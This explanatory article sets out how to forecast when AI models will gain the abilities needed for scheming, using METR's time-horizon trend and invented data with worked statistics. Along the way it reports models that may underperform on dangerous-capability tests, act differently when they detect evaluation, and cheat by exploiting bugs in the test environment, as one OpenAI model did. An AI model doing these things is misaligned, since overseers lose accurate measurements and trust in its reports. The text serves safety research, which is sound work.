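# Forecasting when AI models will cross a scheming-capability threshold, with uncertainty in both the trend and the threshold

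## What a crossing-date forecast for AI scheming is

A crossing-date forecast estimates when AI models will become able to do something dangerous. Evaluators give successive models the same tests, plot the scores against the models' release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it until it reaches a score high enough for the danger to be real. The crossing date is when the line reaches that score. Forecasts for scheming are uncertain because the line is based on a handful of models and nobody knows exactly what score is high enough.

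### Scheming and the abilities it needs

Scheming means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, add that the pursuit must be strategic, with planning over several steps. A model that has unintended aims but doesn't try to hide them is misaligned but isn't scheming. Earlier writers mostly used the word for behaviour during training. Balesni and colleagues also apply it to behaviour that first appears when the model is in use.

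They also split the risk into factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A crossing-date forecast informs only P(can scheme), the probability that a model is able to scheme. A model could have every ability it needed and never scheme, and controls could stop a model that did. The crossing date is therefore the date from which developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is unable to scheme, rather than a predicted date of harm.

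No test measures the ability to scheme directly, so evaluators measure precursors, the abilities a model would need in order to scheme. According to Balesni and colleagues, a model must be able to recognize that someone with opposing goals has influence over it through oversight, and then play along temporarily, get around the oversight, or change the other party's goals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists related abilities such as deception, oversight evasion and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to obtain and use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading models were starting to reliably show instances of situational awareness.

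The sufficiency threshold is the precursor score at which the ability is enough for the threat to be real. It differs from the capability thresholds in company policies, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined capabilities at which extra safety measures are deemed necessary. Companies choose those thresholds themselves and may well have set them on the wrong side of the sufficiency threshold, which is a fact about models and their surroundings that nobody has observed. Bengio and colleagues note that experts do not agree on what combination or level of abilities a loss of control would require, and that abilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand. Estimates of the sufficiency threshold should therefore be ranges.

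### Why developers and institutes want a date

A developer can use a model's current score to judge whether it has reached the threshold, but can learn little from it about how much time is left before a model does. That matters because precautions take time. Response time is how long it takes to put precautions in place after deciding to do so, and lead time is the time between a warning and the crossing date. A warning is usable if the lead time is longer than the response time.

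*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this use of forecasts at Google DeepMind for human misuse of AI. The developer defines a capability threshold, maps it to a test score, and prepares mitigations "on appropriate timescales based on forecasts of when the threshold will be achieved". The case for forecasting a date seems even stronger for scheming. A developer worried about misuse can test a finished model and decline to release it, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a powerful misaligned model could cause a loss of control during training or internal use, so a test after training may come too late. Governments have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues think that managing a potential loss of control could require substantial advance preparation,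 even though the timing of the risk is unusually unclear.

Barnett and Thiergart are nonetheless sceptical of this approach. Forecasting from precursors assumes that precursors exist, that evaluators can measure them, and that they appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability to leave what some companies call a safety buffer in their policies. The buffer may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears between scheduled evaluations. The precursor and the dangerous ability may also appear together, because a third development produced both.

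A crossing-date forecast partly addresses the worry about a small buffer, because the forecaster has to estimate the buffer's size and the error in that estimate. Balesni and colleagues argue that the basic ability to come up with scheming and carry it out is a prerequisite for any harm from a scheming model, which makes it a better precursor than one that merely tends to appear earlier. But the prerequisite and the harm could still arrive at the same time, and a crossing-date forecast doesn't address that possibility.

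### The best documented case: METR's time horizon

The best documented calculation of this kind measures software ability, not scheming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. The horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

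Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them, in over 800 attempts. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

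With a horizon for each model, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on this scale means the horizon grows exponentially, so the trend can be summarized by its doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, they estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

They then chose a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to produce economic value after about that long. Their central estimate for the crossing was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the far end). A rough check starting from OpenAI's o3 gives an earlier date, around the end of 2028. METR added o3 to the series in April 2025 with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and 167 hours is about 91 times that, or six and a half doublings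 at 207 days each. The paper's estimate is later because o3 lies above the fitted line.

The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024 models alone. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months. At four months per doubling, the same six and a half doublings would end in mid-2027.

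This series is the one to learn from because it contains every step of a crossing-date forecast, from raw scores to a range of dates. METR also publishes the analysis code and raw data, and outsiders have scrutinised them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time strongly predicts how hard METR's software tasks are for models, but cautions that a jump in horizon between 2 and 30 minutes does not mean the same as a jump elsewhere on the scale. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reworks METR's records of individual runs and describes other re-analyses, including one by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. No published series on a scheming precursor has had this kind of scrutiny.

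In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment.

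The parallel with scheming has limits. Kwa and colleagues could define their threshold as exactly 167 hours, but the threshold for scheming has to be discovered. And a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly on it, as Barnett and Thiergart warn, so the ability being measured could lower the score. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks an ability somewhat closer to scheming. It measures how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, when an overseer would have nothing to read. It puts GPT-5.5's time horizon at about three minutes and finds that the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

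### The basic relation

Let a be the score at year 0, b the gain in score per year, and θ the sufficiency threshold. The score at time t is a + bt. Setting this equal to θ and solving for t gives the crossing date:

crossing date = (θ − a) / b

In METR's case the score is the logarithm of the horizon, θ is the logarithm of 167 hours, and b is one doubling every 207 days, or about 1.8 doublings a year.

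An error in any of the three quantities moves the date. If θ is too low by some amount, the forecast is too early by that amount divided by b, and the same holds if a is too high. For example, suppose the threshold requires 80% success rather than 50%. In METR's data, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The stricter standard therefore lowers a by two to two and a half doublings, barely changes b, and delays the crossing by 13 to 17 months.

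An error in b, by contrast, matters more the further away the crossing is. A slope that is 20% too steep barely shifts the forecast date if the crossing is a few months away, but shifts it by about a year if the crossing is five years away.

Trend uncertainty is the joint uncertainty about a and b, the parameters of the fitted line, and it grows with distance from the data. Threshold uncertainty is uncertainty about θ. More models and better tests reduce trend uncertainty, but they don't reduce threshold uncertainty unless someone also learns how the scores relate to real danger.

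The relation also assumes steady progress per calendar year, which is a stronger assumption than many safety plans make. Shah and colleagues assume that ability will not jump sharply as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually. They explicitly assume nothing about the pace in calendar time, because AI systems that automate AI research could speed it up.

### Six invented models

The table uses invented data for three developers, A, B and C, each of which has released two models. An evaluator has given all six models the same test of one precursor to scheming, such as the ability to tell evaluation from real use. Today is year 1.8, when C releases its newer model.

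| Developer | Year of release | Pass rate | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7% | −2.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 18% | −1.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 13% | −1.9 |
| A | 1.0 | 21% | −1.3 |
| B | 1.4 | 45% | −0.2 |
| C | 1.8 | 43% | −0.3 |

The last column gives the logit of the pass rate p, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit is 0 at a pass rate of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Logits suit a straight-line trend because they have no upper limit, while a straight line through the pass rates themselves can rise above the maximum of 100%. For example, B's models rise from 18% to 45% in one year, and a line through those two figures would pass 100% before year 3.5.

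It also puts gains on a common scale. A's models improve by 14 percentage points in a year and B's by 27, but both gain exactly 1.3 logits, so their odds of passing rise by the same factor of about 3.7. On METR's curve, the logit of the pass rate is β(log h − log t), so if horizons grow exponentially and β stays the same from model to model, the logit for a task of fixed length rises in a straight line over time.

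The six scores do not rise steadily. C's first model appears later than B's but scores lower. Some of this could be chance, and some could come from post-training (training after the initial training on text, such as reinforcement learning), which differs between developers and can shift a precursor score.

Developer A's two models give a = −2.6 and b = 1.3. If we assume for illustration that a model is dangerous once it passes 79% of the time (a logit of 1.3), the crossing date is (1.3 + 2.6)/1.3, or year 3.0, which is 1.2 years from today. With the same a, a true slope of 1.0 would move the date to year 3.9, and a slope of 1.6 would move it to year 2.4. If a pass rate of 50% were enough to make a model dangerous, A's original line would cross the threshold at year 2.0, about ten weeks from today.

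A developer that needs a year to put its precautions in place would be just in time in the first of these cases and far too late in the last, and it can't tell from A's two scores which case it is in. It needs to know how wide the distribution of crossing dates is when both the line and the threshold are uncertain, and whether enough of that distribution lies more than a year away for a warning today to be usable.

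## Collecting the scores and estimating their error

The six invented models each have one pass rate on the same test. Real measurements of scheming precursors come from different tests, and few cover leading models. Some developers report a result without a number.

### Published scores

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) introduced tests of situational awareness and of stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Google runs these tests on its own models. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, though one passage of the report gives the number of stealth tests as five. The model did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, with clear gains on two situational awareness tests and a clear drop on one stealth test.

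A line through two generations with similar scores is almost flat and may never reach the threshold. This offers little reassurance, because 15 tests can't show whether a model has improved by a moderate amount. The next model in the series, described in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), also seems to have done better. According to a commentary on the release, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google judged the model too inconsistent to qualify for the relevant capability levels. Google also reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine-learning research and misalignment, but gave no details, so the gains can't be plotted.

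In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a separate formal level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment. The framework defines the level in words, without a score.

Researchers have tested many more models for evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Most of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and excludes the Qwen family because of anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) is partly a reply and describes the earlier finding as a power law, with awareness rising steadily with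 size across families. It disputes that finding because no simple law held across the three families in its own sample of 11 models, six of which are Qwen models.

The broadest of these studies, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), reports 37 runs with open models, of which 24 beat chance. It scores them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819 that Needham and colleagues reported in 2025.

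Size mattered less than post-training. Scores rose by about 0.07 with each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. The largest gain from instruction tuning equals the gain expected from a 270-fold increase in size. Two models of the same size and date can therefore have very different scores.

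These studies help explain what drives a precursor to scheming, but they are less useful for forecasting a date. All three relate evaluation awareness to model size. A forecaster could look up the release dates, but the resulting trend would cover small open models, while the threat comes from the most capable ones. The scores also come from different tests, and if evaluation awareness is several abilities, they shouldn't be combined into one trend. The previous section's series on time horizons without written reasoning does include release dates and leading models, but hiding one's reasoning is only part of what scheming requires.

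A series of precursor scores meant to estimate P(can scheme) should exclude misbehavior rates, which measure a model's propensity to misbehave and so inform P(will scheme). *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports such rates for Gemini models, which misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% under a more adversarial auditor.

### Choosing the axes and the models

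Release date is the natural horizontal axis for forecasting a date. Kwa and colleagues used the day the developer first publicly announced each model. This is a weak choice for scheming because developers use models internally before releasing them. If they do so for four months, a line based on release dates will put the crossing four months after the first dangerous model exists.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is closer to the causes of progress than calendar time is, so a trend in compute would better account for a slowdown in spending. But the forecaster must then predict compute as well. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models doubles every 6 to 10 months, so a tenfold increase could take 20 to 33 months. Compute is also a poor guide to any precursor that depends mainly on post-training, as evaluation awareness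 seems to.

A third option is an index of general capability, built from many benchmarks. The forecaster fits the precursor score to the index, fits the index to time, and multiplies the two slopes. The attraction is that far more models have an index value than a precursor score, so the second slope is comparatively well known. The cost is that the errors compound. If they are independent, the relative error in the product is roughly

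√(r₁² + r₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the relative errors in the two slopes. Errors of 15% and 10% give 18%. The method also assumes that the precursor will keep its present relation to general capability, and a change in post-training could break that relation. I would be inclined to say the same of any indirect axis; release date at least makes no claim about causes.

The next choice is which models to include. The threat arrives with the first model that can scheme, which is a reason to fit only record-setters, the models that beat every earlier score. When METR re-measured its series on a larger set of tasks, it left out models far from the frontier because they were unlikely to change the trend, and 11 of the 14 models it kept were state of the art at release. With little data, though, the choice matters. A least-squares line through all six invented models rises by 1.3 logits a year and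 reaches the illustrative threshold of 79% at year 2.9. A line through only the four record-setters, both of A's models and both of B's, rises by 1.5 logits a year and reaches the threshold at year 2.5. Selecting record-setters also partly selects for lucky scores, which biases the line upwards.

The vertical scale should show steady progress as a straight line, so horizons go on a logarithmic scale and pass rates on a logit scale. For horizons, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation, and that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. For pass rates, a model series that starts at 2% and gains 1.3 logits every year will score 2%, 7%, 22%, 50%, 79% and 93% in successive years. On the raw scale, this looks like a slow start, a burst and then a plateau, and a forecaster who extended a straight line through the first three rates would put the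 crossing much too late.

A model that passes no tasks has a logit of minus infinity, so forecasters usually add half a success and half a failure before calculating. Tests that a model can pass by guessing have a floor above zero. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, for example, so a forecaster should rescale AUROC scores so that 0.5 becomes 0 before converting them to logits. With this adjustment, the gap between Qwen3-14B and the human baseline is about 0.9 logits, compared with 0.6 without it.

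### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the tasks it might have contained, and a different selection would give a different score. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error in logits is

SE = 1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

Suppose the invented test has 40 tasks. The last column of the table converts the standard error to years of progress by dividing it by 1.3 logits a year.

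| Developer | Year of release | Pass rate | Standard error (logits) | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.4 | 18% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.8 | 13% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| A | 1.0 | 21% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.4 | 45% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| C | 1.8 | 43% | 0.32 | 0.25 |

A's first score measures progress half as precisely as B's second score, even though its standard error in raw pass rate is smaller (4 percentage points versus 8). A's score is near the bottom of the scale, where a few percentage points represent a lot of improvement.

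These errors are large compared with the differences between models. C's newest model scores 0.1 logits below B's, but the standard error of that difference would be 0.45 if the two errors were independent. The lower score is therefore no evidence that C is behind. Halving the errors would require four times as many tasks.

Google's results are much less precise than this. By the same formula, 3 passes out of 11 have a standard error of 0.68 logits, and a rough 95% interval for the underlying pass rate runs from 9% to 59%. For 1 pass out of 4, the interval runs from 3% to 76%. Fifty attempts per model help establish how well the model does on those particular tests, but not how it would do on others.

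The formula assumes that tasks are independent and that each is either passed or failed. It overestimates the error when repeated attempts at a task give mixed results, and underestimates it when tasks resemble each other, because ten versions of one puzzle provide little more information than one.

### METR's bootstrap and the errors models share

METR's series measures software ability, not scheming, but its treatment of sampling error would suit any precursor. Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with new data by redrawing the existing data many times. They drew task families at random with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They then drew tasks within each family in the same way, and drew from the model's runs on each task. From these draws they recalculated the horizons and the trend. They repeated this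 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Drawing whole families of tasks accounts for the similarity between tasks in the same family. For example, one family consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can solve one can probably solve the next. Kwa and colleagues also weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

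The resulting intervals for individual models are wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the original tasks gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval for the doubling time is narrower, at about 19% either way.

The slope is better known than the scores because the models share much of their error. They all take the same tasks, and a selection that happens to be easy raises every score. Call this shared error s. The least-squares slope is

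b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) · yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ and yᵢ are the release date and score of model i, and t̄ is the average date. Adding s to every score adds s · Σ(tᵢ − t̄) to the numerator, and that sum is always zero. The slope doesn't change.

The crossing date still moves by s divided by b, so if the invented test makes every model look 0.3 logits better than it is, the forecast is about 12 weeks too early. Over METR's longer range, errors of this kind matter less than errors in the slope. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the date when models reach a horizon of one working month is 0.6 years later if the horizon of OpenAI's o1 is halved, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time is doubled. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds a roughly tenfold error in METR's 80% horizons, but reports that correcting it moves the forecast dates by no more than about a year because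 the correction shifts the whole line.

An error cancels out of the slope only if it affects old and new models alike. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

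The human times are another source of uneven error. Of the 31 tasks in the larger set that take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Those tasks matter mainly for the newest models. If the estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Elicitation error

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and a scaffold (the software that lets a model take actions) to get the model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation makes a score too low, so the error is mostly in one direction, and testing on more tasks won't reduce it.

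For this reason, Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound. They spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the other models the same scaffold with minor changes at most. METR later changed the scaffold when it moved to new evaluation software, but kept the tasks the same. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only the differences for GPT-4o and o3 were statistically significant.

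For precursors to scheming, the problem is probably worse. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks but cautioned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of these abilities. Developers have years of practice at getting models to write good code, but far less at getting them to show how well they can deceive. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as the Gemini models did, usually by acting more safely.

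Both a constant shortfall and a growing one make the forecast too late. If the invented test understates every model by 0.5 logits, the true crossing is at year 2.5, not 2.9. If instead the shortfall grows steadily from zero for the oldest model to 0.5 for the newest, the true slope is about 1.6 and the crossing is at year 2.4. The second case is more worrying because the shortfall will presumably keep growing, so the measured slope will stay too low.

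### METR's error analysis of March 2026

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The old method penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then estimated the size of other sources of error.

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
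|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way; the published intervals include this | Also included in the intervals |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks, about 15% of the total | Mostly similar; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Noise in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models; anything from 0% to 60% is possible | Perhaps 20% higher; 0% to 50% is possible |
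| More complex statistical models | Unclear, but probably within the intervals | Unclear, but probably within the intervals |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important of these. The others are smaller, but most lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so they don't average out as random errors would. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 40% reduction in the horizon equals a little over three months of progress.

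The curve's shape affects the estimate because of easy tasks. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute, but models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. A version of the curve with the same steepness for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

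Noise in the human times also inflates long horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones where the error was upward. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR warns against relying on the number.

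Claude Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive model in nearly all of these checks because it was the strongest, and so sat closest to the upper limit of the task set, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A weaker model's curve is held in place by plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than its horizon. A model near the limit reliably fails few tasks, so its horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

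### Why the newest score matters most

Extrapolation puts the most weight on the score that is hardest to measure. The height of a fitted line at a future date t* is a weighted sum of the scores, and for an ordinary least-squares line through n models the weight on model i is

wᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)(t* − t̄) / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

For the six invented models and the forecast crossing at year 2.9, the newest score has a weight of 1.01, the two middle scores have weights of 0.07 and 0.26, and the oldest has a weight of −0.67. An error in the newest score therefore changes the forecast score by about the same amount, while an error in a middle score has much less effect. Raising C's newest score by one standard error moves the crossing about 12 weeks earlier, and lowering it by the same amount moves the crossing 14 weeks later.

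The oldest score also has a lot of influence, and its standard error is nearly twice as large. A fit that gives precise scores more weight reduces the oldest model's weight to −0.36 but raises the newest model's to 1.22. Errors grow more when there are fewer models. With only A's two models, an error in the newer score triples by year 3.0.

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how uncertain a newest score can be. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

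| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

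This uncertainty comes from a decision about what counts as success, so no sampling formula would have revealed it. Evaluators will face the same decision when they score precursor tests. A model that gets around a stealth test by an unintended route has failed the test as designed, but may well have shown the ability the test was meant to detect. METR also observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no score for it.

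A forecaster can at least check how much the forecast depends on the newest model by refitting the line without it. In the invented data, leaving out C's newest model moves the crossing from year 2.9 to about year 2.7. A developer that is now at year 1.8 and needs a year to prepare would be ready at year 2.8, so the central forecast leaves it enough time only if that model's score is included.

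## Fitting one trend to models from different developers

The six invented models differ in developer, and perhaps in post-training, as well as in date. One equation covers all of this:

y = a + b·t + u + c·z + error

Here y is a model's score in logits and t is its release date. As before, b is the gain per year and a is the level at year 0, now averaged over developers. The developer's level, u, is how far its models score above or below the average for their date. The variable z is 1 for a model with a new kind of post-training and 0 otherwise, so c is the number of logits that the new post-training adds.

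Six scores are too few to estimate all these terms together, so a forecaster has to leave some out. The table shows three ways to do this. The threshold is now 1.5 logits, or a pass rate of 82%, slightly stricter than the earlier 79%.

| Fit | Slope (logits a year) | 95% interval | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.30 | 0.51 to 2.09 | 3.06 |
| A level for each developer, common slope | 1.40 | 0.97 to 1.83 | A 2.96, B 2.58, C 3.16 |
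| One line with a post-training step | 0.86 | −0.73 to 2.44 | 3.64 |

The same six scores give dates more than a year apart.

### One line for all six models

The simplest fit drops u and c. The average release date is 0.9 and the average score is −1.3. Multiplying each model's distance from the average date by its distance from the average score, and adding up, gives 2.78. The squared distances from the average date add up to 2.14. The slope is the ratio:

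b = 2.78 / 2.14 = 1.30

The scores lie off this line by a typical 0.41 logits (the residual standard deviation), so the standard error of the slope is 0.41/√2.14, or 0.28. Estimating a level and a slope from six scores leaves four degrees of freedom, and with so few a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore 0.51 to 2.09. The line reaches the threshold at

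0.9 + (1.5 + 1.3) / 1.299 = 3.06

Kwa and colleagues' line through METR's time horizons, which measure software ability and not scheming, likewise has no term for the developer.

This method treats the six scores as independent observations, but the errors suggest that they aren't, because each developer's models fall on the same side of the line. B's both lie 0.45 logits above it, A's both lie 0.13 below it, and C's lie 0.47 and 0.17 below it. A developer's successive models share training data, code, staff and post-training methods, so whatever made the first one unusually good or bad at a test probably affects the next one too. We learn a good deal about how fast B is improving from its second model, but we would learn more about the level of the industry from a model by a fourth developer.

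Ignoring differences in level between developers can bias the slope. If the evaluator had tested only A's first model and B's second, the slope would be 2.4 logits over 1.4 years, or 1.7 a year, because B's higher level would look like progress. The full data set avoids most of this problem because each developer has one early and one late model.

Real series are often less balanced across developers. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reanalysed 15 record-setting models from METR's data, 11 of which came from OpenAI. A trend fitted to those models largely describes one developer's progress.

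### A separate level for each developer

Giving each developer its own level removes the differences between developers from the slope. Only the gains within each developer remain. All three developers happen to have released their models exactly a year apart, with gains of 1.3 logits for A, 1.3 for B and 1.6 for C, so the common slope is the average of the three:

b = (1.3 + 1.3 + 1.6) / 3 = 1.40

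The gains have a standard deviation of 0.17, so their mean has a standard error of 0.17/√3 = 0.10. Fitting three levels and a slope uses four of the six degrees of freedom. With two left, the interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way, from 0.97 to 1.83.

That is half the width of the first interval despite the larger multiplier, and it's probably too narrow. On a 40-task test, sampling error alone should make the gains differ by more than half a logit if the errors are independent. Using those sampling errors instead gives a standard error of about 0.35 and an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, hardly narrower than the one from the single line. Because all the models take the same tasks, some of the error cancels, so the correct width may lie in between. But the close agreement among these three gains is only weak evidence of how closely the next three would agree.

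With a common slope, each developer's line has its own height. At year 0 the lines stand at −2.65 for A, −2.11 for B and −2.92 for C, so the crossing dates are:

- A: (1.5 + 2.65) / 1.40 = 2.96
- B: (1.5 + 2.11) / 1.40 = 2.58
- C: (1.5 + 2.92) / 1.40 = 3.16

### The first crossing by any developer

A single trend line fitted to all developers' models estimates when a typical developer's model will cross the threshold, but a government preparing for loss of control needs to know when the first model will cross it, whoever builds it. One model able to scheme could do harm beyond the company that trained it, and other developers' precautions would not contain it.

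In the invented data, B's line crosses the threshold nearly six months before the single line does. At year 1.8, B's crossing is about nine months away, compared with about 15 months for the single line. A regulator that needs a year to prepare would have enough time under the single-line forecast but would already be late under B's. C still needs its own crossing date, year 3.16, to judge how long it can argue that its models are unable to scheme.

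Independent errors in developers' forecast dates make the expected first crossing earlier, even when no developer is ahead. Suppose three developers all have a forecast date of year 3.0, each with an independent error of 0.4 years. At least one will probably cross early, and on average the first crossing comes at year 2.66. With six developers, it comes at about year 2.5. Errors that affect every developer equally, such as a wrong threshold, don't have this effect, so a forecaster has to separate them from errors specific to one developer.

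The leading developers are close enough in general ability that any of them could cross the threshold first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one measure, found several leading labs quite close together. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released within two weeks in February 2026 scored 156.2, 155.0 and 154.6. The top score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap between the first and third of these models is about six weeks of progress.

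METR's software data support the same conclusion. On its original tasks, METR measured a horizon of 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two days later. The difference is about a quarter of a doubling and well within the error of either measurement.

Models from different developers could differ more in a precursor to scheming, such as evaluation awareness, than in general ability, because few developers train for the precursor deliberately and post-training can change it by accident. B's seven-month lead over C would be large for general ability but may not be for evaluation awareness.

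Fitting the trend only to record-setting models is another way to estimate the first crossing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this, and in the invented data the method gives year 2.63, close to B's own date. But the developer still matters in a series of records. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records among reasoning models on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026. Some records came from stronger versions of a model that already held the record, such as GPT-5 Pro after GPT-5, and are hardly new observations.

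### Partial pooling and the size of B's lead

B's early date depends on a lead of 0.45 logits, which is estimated from two scores and may be partly luck. Fitting a single line treats the whole lead as luck and fitting separate levels treats none of it as luck, while partial pooling allows for part of it to be luck.

It treats the developers' levels as draws from a bell curve centred on the industry average, with standard deviation τ. Each developer's estimated level is then its own average distance from the line multiplied by

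w = n·τ² / (n·τ² + σ²)

where n is the number of models it has released and σ is the noise in a single score. If developers differ a lot (large τ), w is close to 1 and the method trusts the developer's own scores. If scores are noisy or the developer has few models, w is close to 0 and the method pulls the developer towards the average.

The next table shows the results of applying this to the invented data, with the slope re-estimated each time. σ is 0.4 logits, a typical sampling error for the 40-task test.

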